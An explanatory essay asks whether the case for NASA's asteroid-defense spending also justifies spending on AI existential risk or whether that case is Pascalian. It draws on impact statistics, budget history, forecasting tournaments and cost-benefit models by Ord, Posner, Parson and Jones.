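# Does Spending on Asteroid Defense Justify Spending on AI Risk, or Is AI Risk Pascalian?

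## The argument from asteroid defense, and what asteroid defense costs

Planetary defense is the work of finding and tracking asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, and preparing to deflect them. NASA pays for most of it, and has spent about $300 million a year on it in the mid-2020s. Few people object to this spending, even though the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit in the next hundred years is well under one in a million. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if a government is sensible to guard against such an unlikely disaster, it should guard against an AI disaster too. Critics reply that astronomers measure the odds of an impact, while the odds of an AI catastrophe are guesses.

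The disaster in question is usually existential. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, for instance if civilization collapsed and never recovered.

Both sides also use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $100. A smoke alarm that halves the chance saves $50 in expectation, so it is worth buying at $20 a year even though the house will almost certainly not burn. The case for buying it depends on the risk reduction, which is the amount by which the alarm lowers the probability of a fire, and not only on the size of the risk.

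The same arithmetic can lead to strange conclusions. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who cannot settle whether God exists should live as a believer, because belief requires a finite sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager is worth taking however unlikely God's existence may be. Critics who call the case for AI spending "Pascalian" mean that it too gets its force from multiplying vast stakes by a tiny probability.

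### The argument in premises

Written out with the steps that people usually leave unsaid, the argument from asteroid defense goes roughly like this:

1. Society is right to pay for protection against catastrophes that are very unlikely in any given year, such as asteroid impacts, house fires and car crashes. Hardly anyone disputes this.
2. A catastrophe caused by AI is at least as likely as a catastrophic asteroid impact, and would be at least as bad. Critics who call the AI odds guesswork are attacking this premise.
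3. Money spent on AI risk would lower the risk by enough to be worth the cost. People who accept the danger, but doubt that anyone knows how to buy safety from it, object here.
4. Weighing the stakes by the probability is a sound way to decide, even when the probability is very small. The comparison with Pascal's wager is an objection to this premise.
5. Therefore AI risk deserves at least as much spending as asteroid defense.

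The comparison with asteroids matters more to the argument than the comparisons with house fires and car crashes. Houses burn and cars crash every day, so insurers can count the cases, and a household that buys a smoke alarm is guarding against a risk whose frequency is well known. Nobody has ever seen an asteroid kill a large part of humanity. If spending on asteroid defense is reasonable, then it can be reasonable to spend public money on a disaster without precedent in human history, which is the point where the case for spending on AI risk most needs support.

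### Toby Ord's version

The best-known numbers for the comparison come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years from each of several causes. He went through the list in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

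| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) | 1 in 10 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

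On these figures, AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets. Ord thinks even the smaller risk deserves attention. He compared a one-in-a-million risk to the chance of dying on a drive to the shops, which is high enough to justify putting on a seat belt.

Ord is open about the very different foundations of the two estimates. Astronomers put the chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometers across hitting Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. They believe they have found every one of the few that come near Earth, and none is on course to hit in the next hundred years, so Ord puts this century's chance about a hundred times lower. His one in a million estimate is higher, presumably because it includes comets, which are harder to spot and arrive faster, and some asteroids just under 10 kilometers across. It also depends on a judgment about whether people could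 survive the darkened skies and failed harvests that would follow an impact.

Estimates of AI risk rest almost entirely on judgment. Ord gives even odds that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one in five chance that they lose control of their future if they do, which makes the combined chance one in ten. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect readers of the book to feel compelled to adopt such figures. He published them because a word like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten, and he thought it almost irresponsible to leave readers to guess which.

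If the true figure is anywhere near one in ten, though, the risk seems too large for the comparison with Pascal's wager. How much a given sum of money would reduce the risk is a separate question. Ord himself dislikes the style of argument the critics have in mind. He said people worried about existential risk used to multiply chances of one in 10²⁰ by astronomical numbers of lives. He thinks the case doesn't need such calculations, because the destruction of everything people value would be plainly bad and the chance of it is not tiny.

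His total of one in six assumes that humanity will respond to the danger. If people mostly kept ignoring these risks, his estimate would be about one in three. He expects near misses and visible demonstrations of power to make governments take the risks seriously, particularly those from AI and engineered pandemics. He repeated the one-in-six total in July 2021 in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), where he also put the chance of a 10-kilometer asteroid striking this century at about 1 in 150 million.

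Ord cites asteroid defense partly with admiration. Scientists did not confirm that asteroids make impact craters until 1960, and Luis and Walter Alvarez did not propose that an impact had killed the dinosaurs until 1980. Within two decades, researchers had won support from both parties in Congress for a search of the skies, which found most of what it was meant to find. Ord called this "a real success story", but he was "not that optimistic" that people working on other risks could repeat it. The astronomers were lucky that a comet hit Jupiter and made the evening news, and that Hollywood made two films about impacts. The danger was also easy to explain. Wiblin suggested, and Ord agreed, that there are no asteroid deniers because anyone can grasp what a falling rock does, and that AI is harder in this respect.

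He was surprised to learn, while writing the book, that none of the proposed ways of deflecting an asteroid would work on one big enough to cause extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometers across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometer across, so it is a thousand times harder to push. Engineers have concentrated on smaller objects, which hit far more often and could destroy a city or a region. This complicates the precedent, because although telescopes have done a good deal to rule out extinction-size asteroids, the work on deflection is aimed at disasters that humanity would survive. Governments can justify that work as they justify flood barriers, without any view about existential risk.

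In *The Precipice*, Ord warns that a method for pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to push one toward it, by accident or in a war. He considers an impact caused this way extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a greater danger than a natural one. An effort to reduce a very small risk can therefore add to it, and anyone proposing to spend money on AI risk has to consider that possibility too.

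Ord thinks the world spends far too little on other risks. One of his examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Lacey reports in *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* that Ord told a Nuclear Threat Initiative seminar that humanity spends less on protecting its long-term potential than on ice cream. He proposed starting with 1% of global GDP, which is more than $1 trillion a year for existential risks of all kinds, or over three thousand times what NASA spends on asteroids. The argument from asteroid defense concludes only that AI deserves at least as much as asteroids get, so a reader could accept all of it and still be far from agreeing to that sum.

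### How planetary defense came to be funded

Whether the asteroid budget can serve as a yardstick depends on how Congress set it. Very little of the history suggests that Congress estimated the expected damage from impacts and spent accordingly. If it had, the budget would show what a society thinks a small reduction in a catastrophic risk is worth.

In 1989 the asteroid 4581 Asclepius passed close to Earth, and the next year Congress ordered a study of how to search for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left a mark in its clouds about the size of Earth. That year, members of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a program to find near-Earth objects at least a kilometer across. NASA began one, called Spaceguard, in 1998. It cost between $3 million and $5 million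 a year.

The asteroid Apophis drew attention in 2004, and in 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target, to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. This target was based partly on calculation. A NASA study team had recommended the 140-meter threshold in 2003 after comparing the cost of various searches with the damage they could be expected to avert. But Congress did not provide enough money to meet the target. For five years after the law passed, the search continued on less than $4 million a year, about 0.02% of NASA's spending and less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, published by The Planetary Society, which campaigns for this kind of spending. The Society concluded before the deadline that NASA could no longer meet it.

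Funding for asteroid searches rose when NASA wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a program to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid instead, which meant finding a suitable one. In the same budget, the White House requested $20.4 million for asteroid searches, about five times the previous amount. The next big increase, a request for $40 million, followed in 2013. NASA's stated reason was a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. An object some 20 meters across had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk that February, injuring well over a thousand people, mostly with flying glass, and this may also have contributed to the increase.

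NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016 to run the searches and plan for a possible impact. Its first spacecraft was DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test. Congress began adding money for DART in 2017, before NASA had asked for any, probably at the urging of members from Maryland, where a Johns Hopkins University laboratory would build it. The laboratory's engineers were running out of planetary missions to work on. In September 2022 DART flew into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. This was the first time people had measurably changed the path of a body in space. The European Space Agency launched a follow-up mission, Hera, in October 2024 to reach the pair in late 2026 and measure the results at close range.

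NEO Surveyor, the telescope that NASA needs to meet the 2005 target, was harder to fund. It will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones that ordinary telescopes miss. For years its designers entered it in NASA's competitions for planetary science missions, but it lost each time because its purpose is to protect people and the competing missions promised more science. It moved forward only after planetary defense got its own budget line in 2019. NASA JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* gives the launch date as no earlier than September 2027, seven years after the survey's deadline.

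So frightening events led Congress to pass laws and order studies, while the budget mostly followed the needs of astronauts, laboratories and NASA's own departments. The case for searching hardly changed. If anything, the danger from the largest asteroids had shrunk by the time the budget rose sharply, since the cheap early surveys had found most of them. It still made sense to look for the smaller ones, which strike more often. But the budget grew fortyfold in a decade on much the same evidence about the risk, so its size is a poor guide to what anyone believes the protection is worth. Defenders of the argument need a reason to think the spending is right other than the fact that it happens.

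### The budget now

NASA's spending on planetary defense has gone through roughly these stages. The figures from 2024 onward come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), and the years are US fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defense at NASA |
|---|---|
| 1998 to 2010 | $3 million to $5 million a year |
| 2011 (request) | $20.4 million |
| 2014 (request) | $40 million |
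| 2019 | about $150 million |
| 2023 | $137.8 million |
| 2024 | $296.7 million |
| 2026 (request) | $304.2 million |
| 2027 (projection from 2025) | $346.3 million |
| 2028 (projection from 2025) | $81.0 million |

The total for 2025 was probably close to the 2024 total, because Congress held NASA's funding flat. According to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested. If the rest of the program received what NASA asked for, planetary defense got about $338 million in total.

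Congress has not yet settled the amount for 2027. In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46%, and Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 missions that would probably end. NEO Surveyor was not among them. Dreier groups it with two other missions that are close to launch and at the peak of construction, so the White House may have kept it for reasons unrelated to asteroid defense. The request is also hard to compare with earlier ones because NASA had not released its spending plan for 2026, which the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) notes left no baseline for the smaller accounts.

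In May, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, enough to keep the launch on schedule (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). The full House had still not passed that bill by mid-November, when a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, slightly more than in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Congress has until December 11, 2026, to decide (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Money for the telescope seems fairly safe whatever happens to the rest of NASA's budget. Members of both parties backed planetary defense at a House hearing (*NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*).

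NASA projects a drop in 2028 because the telescope should be in space by then. NEO Surveyor accounted for $255.7 million of the $296.7 million in 2024, or 86%. Everything else, including ground-based telescopes and the coordination office, cost about $41 million. "As much as we spend on asteroids" could therefore mean $300 million a year or more while a spacecraft is under construction, and well under $100 million once it has launched.

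## How to estimate the probability: impact records and expert forecasts

Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids directly instead of inferring it from the asteroid budget, which is a poor guide. They start with the long-run average risk, based on past impacts and counts of asteroids, and adjust it using orbit calculations for each object they have found. Nobody has comparable data or calculations for AI, and estimates of AI risk come mostly from asking people what they think.

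### How astronomers reach a number

Small objects hit Earth often enough to count. Satellites built to detect nuclear explosions also record the flashes of objects a few meters across breaking up in the atmosphere, and an explosion equal to 10,000 tons of TNT occurs about every two years. In these records, impacts become roughly eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. An explosion a thousand times larger should therefore be about 500 times rarer (8 × 8 × 8), or about once in a thousand years. The explosion that flattened a large area of Siberian forest in 1908 was about that size.

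The rule gets less reliable further from the data. For an asteroid a kilometer across, it predicts an impact about every three million years, but the actual rate is several times higher. Astronomers get a better estimate by counting large asteroids. When nearly every large object a telescope picks up is already in the catalog, few can be missing. The orbits of the known ones then show how often such objects should hit. Craters provide a check over longer periods. Earth has about 200 known craters, and the Moon has kept a much fuller record because it has no weather to wear them away.

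Rough figures for asteroids of each size or larger are as follows.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Share already found | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 meters | 50 to 100 years | under 1% | Broken windows and injuries, as at Chelyabinsk |
| 50 meters | about 1,000 years | under 10% | Destruction of an area the size of a city |
| 140 meters | about 20,000 years | nearly half | Destruction of a region |
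| 1 kilometer | about 600,000 years | over 95% | Possibly worldwide harvest failure |
| 10 kilometers | 100 million to 200 million years | probably all | Mass extinction |

One impact every 600,000 years is a chance of 1 in 6,000 per century. But astronomers have found about 95% of the kilometer-size asteroids that come near Earth, and none of those is on course to hit in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the 5% they haven't found, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 120,000.

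For a single asteroid, astronomers fit an orbit to its measured positions. Each measurement has a small error, so many orbits fit, and on a given future date the asteroid could be anywhere along a stretch of space. The impact probability is roughly the share of that stretch that Earth takes up. If the stretch is 100 Earth diameters long, the probability is 1%. If new observations shorten it to 33 Earth diameters and Earth is still inside, the probability rises to about 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further observations will eventually move the probability toward 100% or 0%.

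This happened with 2024 YR4, an asteroid discovered in December 2024. It is 40 to 90 meters wide, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, and could badly damage a local area. The daily updates in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the chance of an impact on December 22, 2032, at 2.3% and then, on February 18, at 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% after another night's observations, and to 0.004% within the week. While the odds for 2024 YR4 were still rising, Scientific American recalled that those for Apophis, discovered in 2004, had peaked at 2.7% before dropping to zero.

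About one in thirty asteroids with a 3.1% impact probability should hit, so the finding that 2024 YR4 will miss doesn't make that estimate a mistake. Anyone who started out convinced that it would hit, or that it couldn't, would have had to revise that view in light of the same observations.

The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon remained uncertain for longer, and had reached 4.3% when the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. NASA (2026) now expects it to miss the Moon by 13,200 miles. Small asteroids soon become too faint for telescopes on the ground, so astronomers may need a space telescope to determine their chance of impact in time (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

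Some of the uncertainty about impacts is harder to remove. Long-period comets spend thousands of years or more in the outer solar system, so no survey can list them in advance, and astronomers might see one coming only a year or two ahead. These comets probably make up a small share of the danger. Nobody knows exactly how large an object must be to cause a global catastrophe, but the usual estimate is one or two kilometers across. Two-kilometer impacts are about five times rarer than one-kilometer impacts, so the choice of threshold changes the estimated probability of a catastrophe about fivefold, whereas estimates for AI differ by factors of thousands.

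### The case against using AI probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of AI existential risk. A forecaster can try to persuade a skeptic by appealing to past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment, but they think all three fail for AI.

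Past cases help estimate the probability of a new one when they resemble it. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The past cases used for an estimate are called a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, and that AI is an extreme case of this common problem.

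Some skeptics of existential risk estimates accept asteroid impact as the exception, because theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an impact by a 10-kilometer asteroid, but physical laws relate the size of impacts to their frequency, and researchers can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies. Technological progress and government don't follow physical laws like these. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that assumption is right, it doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

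The remaining option is personal judgment. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, have earned some trust on elections and wars. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record makes their forecasts of AI risk reliable. Few people would prepare for aliens to land within a year because someone with an excellent record on elections predicted it.

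They add a statistical argument. Suppose forecasters F and G each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% to any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. A scorer then tries to tell from their results which is better.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. G's floor is ε = 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on a fraction ε of events, and on those F's average advantage is about ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, the advantage is therefore about ε² and ε³, respectively. Random error in an average score shrinks with the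 square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting this advantage takes about a hundred million forecasts (1/ε⁴) under the log score and a trillion (1/ε⁶) under the Brier score.

These numbers depend heavily on the setup. F and G answer different questions, and most of the noise comes from who happened to get the easier ones. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough under either score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A tournament on rare events could therefore identify a forecaster who habitually overestimates the chances of such events. The problem about aliens is harder, since a thousand questions about rare floods and bank failures might reveal very little about anyone's judgment of AI.

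Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Forecasters graded by the log score have a further reason to err on the high side, since the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite.

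### What the forecasters said

The most thorough attempt to collect such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other relevant fields. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast first alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed groups. The organizers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

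They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the organizers report these median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, and from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. So even they, the less worried group, thought AI was almost 90 times as likely to cause extinction as those natural hazards, though their estimates for both were judgments.

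Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Across both groups, the forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten, which covers all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, is well within that range.

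Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they didn't expect ever to be proved wrong. The format may also have contributed. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained of hasty notes and of replies that took a week to arrive, and one commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. In a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

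The choice of experts also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. When the organizers asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. People who work with probabilities are presumably less affected by the wording, but the organizers had not tested that on the participants.

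A deeper reason the two sides did not converge may be that the evidence so far does little to favor one view of AI risk over another. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes this point by comparing AI with asteroids. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much better one theory predicted the evidence than its rival did. A night of telescope data can make that ratio enormous, but another year without an AI disaster leaves it close to 1, because people who expect disaster expect it only once AI is far more powerful. The same event can even push people in opposite directions. If a new model finds a large number of software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is outrunning human control, and another that the warning will lead governments to act in time. The paper concludes that agreement could take far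 longer than any policymaker can wait. That seems right for some disputes, but the participants also disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and evidence on that has been arriving quickly.

### What the later checks can show

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, the experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technological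 progress in general.

Across all the questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had no measurable connection with their view of extinction. The results therefore don't support the inference that the experts are also right about extinction. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that if anyone's figures deserve weight, it is the superforecasters'.

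Misjudging the speed of progress does affect part of the extinction forecast. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters expected AGI too late, correcting that alone would raise their figure about fourfold. It would not raise it to 10%, because most of them also doubted that even AI that capable would kill everyone.

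Newer panels have also struggled to keep up with AI progress. Since 2025 the institute has surveyed experts every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the spring of 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Forecasters did better on 2025 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close on most of them and clearly too low on one.

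The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports the panel's forecasts of catastrophe. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that it will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 10% chance. These forecasts don't update the tournament's extinction figures, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive, but they show how much an expert's estimate can depend on the pace of progress, which anyone can observe.

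### Using a range this wide

Defenders of forecasting reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments need to think about unique events most of all, and like Ord they prefer numbers to vague words. Numbers also let outsiders see opinion change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on February 24. This is a good argument for making forecasts, though war between states is much more familiar than extinction by AI.

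Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify, though not to forecasts in principle. They would prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether uncertainty means that policies should also work if the risk is high. That would seem to me the weak point in their case if they were recommending inaction. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a judgment about probabilities.

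Astronomers can put the chance of an extinction-size impact this century below one in a million because they have searched the sky. Someone with no reference class and no theory has no comparable grounds for giving extinction from AI a probability that low. The same ignorance doesn't justify an estimate of 10% either, and most predictions of the end of the world have deserved very little credence. But AI differs from an alien landing because large companies are openly trying to build the systems that would pose the risk, and they have made faster progress than forecasters expected.

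These figures are directly comparable only if they describe the same outcome under the same assumptions. Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe are different outcomes, and an estimate that assumes a serious effort at safety should be lower than one that doesn't.

The choice of average also matters. If one adviser puts the risk at 10% and another at one in a million, the ordinary average is 5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.03%. For an expected-value calculation, the ordinary average is correct if both advisers are equally likely to be right. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the first adviser's estimate, so it is worth examining how far to trust that adviser. Someone who gives the first adviser only a one in ten chance of being right should use about 1%.

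It is often better to work out how high the risk would have to be to justify a policy. The median forecasts of both groups in the tournament are high enough to justify a policy that is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, but only about the most worried quarter of the AI experts gave forecasts high enough to justify one that requires a risk of 10%. People who disagree about the probability may still agree on what to do. When the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

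## How to work out what a reduction in the risk is worth

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe still have to decide how much to pay to lower it. Governments face the same problem with crash barriers and drinking water. Many judge such safety measures using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money they assign to each expected death avoided. In the United States, it is about $10 million.

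The figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. An official can use the figure to compare a safety measure with the small precautions people already buy, but it isn't the price of any particular person's life.

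### Posner's method and Parson's objection

Richard Posner, a US federal judge who also wrote on economics, applied this way of thinking to asteroids in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). His method, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, starts from spending because the probabilities of catastrophe are often unknown. Dividing the yearly spending against a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would cost gives the yearly probability that the spending implies. If the true probability is probably much higher, the spending is too low.

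One of Posner's cases is a two-kilometer asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people. He valued each life at $2 million, which makes the loss $3 quadrillion. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the danger, which would equal the expected loss if the chance of such an impact were about 1 in 750 million a year. Posner used an estimate of 1 in 250,000 a year, which is 3,000 times higher and makes the expected loss $12 billion a year (Insurance Journal, 2017). Astronomers now think impacts of that size are roughly a twelfth as common as he assumed, but that would still be about 250 times the chance implied by the spending.

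In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, the law professor Edward Parson (2007) found Posner's conclusion about asteroids persuasive but his method much less so. Posner compares total spending with total risk, but a government choosing a budget needs to know what another dollar would achieve. The right amount to spend on a risk is zero if nothing can reduce it, however terrible it is, and may be far below the expected loss if the risk is easy to remove.

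Parson shows that if spending 1% more always lowers the probability of the catastrophe by a%, the best budget is a × P × L, where P is that probability and L is the loss. Posner's rule leaves out a, so it gives the best budget only if a is 1, meaning that doubling the spending always halves the risk. Parson accepts that the omission matters less when the two probabilities are thousands of times apart, since Posner wanted only to know whether spending should go up or down.

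The early asteroid surveys support Parson's argument. They removed most of the risk from large asteroids for a few million dollars a year, so more spending was justified, but far less than $12 billion a year. Posner's test also gives a different answer now. Dividing a budget of $300 million by the same $3 quadrillion loss gives an implied probability of 1 in 10 million a year, which is close to the remaining chance of a kilometer-size impact, about 1 in 12 million. By that measure the spending is about right, although most of the money now goes toward finding smaller asteroids.

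For a 10-kilometer asteroid, Posner cut the value of a life to $50,000, arguing that people care less about risks below one in a million. Parson rejects this. People ignore some tiny risks but overestimate others, especially unfamiliar ones that they dread. The rule also oddly makes each expected death count 40 times less once a risk falls just below one in a million.

### When safety means giving something up

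Posner did not apply his method to AI because he thought, 22 years ago, that superintelligent machines would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. But his book includes a case that may resemble AI more closely than asteroids do.

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, physicists considered whether it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched until Earth was a ball about 100 meters across. Posner guessed that the collider's research was worth $250 million a year, which over ten years would exceed the machine's costs by $400 million. He put the cost of annihilation at $600 trillion and its probability at 1 in 10 million a year. The expected loss over ten years was therefore about $500 million, which was $100 million more than the net benefit.

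Parson points out that other defensible numbers reverse the answer. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN had put the probability at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, which reduces the expected loss to $10 million. The lowest of the Brookhaven team's figures reduces it to $10,000. The collider has since run without producing a strangelet, and further theoretical work has strengthened the case that the disaster is impossible.

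A government that buys a telescope gives up only money, but the only evident way to make the collider safer was not to run it, or to restrict the research. AI seems to fall somewhere in between. Governments can pay for tests of AI systems or research on controlling them, much as they pay for telescopes. But the economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that most of the measures in one prominent set of proposals would also affect AI development. If a safety rule delays a useful medicine by a year, the delay is a loss that won't be counted in any safety budget. Such losses could be large, because the benefits of AI are likely to be much larger than those of a collider. However, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that under some assumptions people would do best not to build the most powerful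 AI at all.

### Jones's estimate for AI

The most widely quoted estimate of how much to spend on AI safety is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. He also notes that during the Covid pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those infected, though he doesn't argue that this was the right amount.

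The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. To find out how much to spend, Jones needs to know how far spending lowers it. His model balances what people give up now against their chance of living to enjoy the future, and the best level of spending satisfies this equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here, s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, so the left side is safety spending divided by everything else people consume. On the right, η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ (delta) is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their consumption. The formula is Parson's corrected rule with η in place of a, except that it measures income differently.

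In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. He counts only people alive today. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

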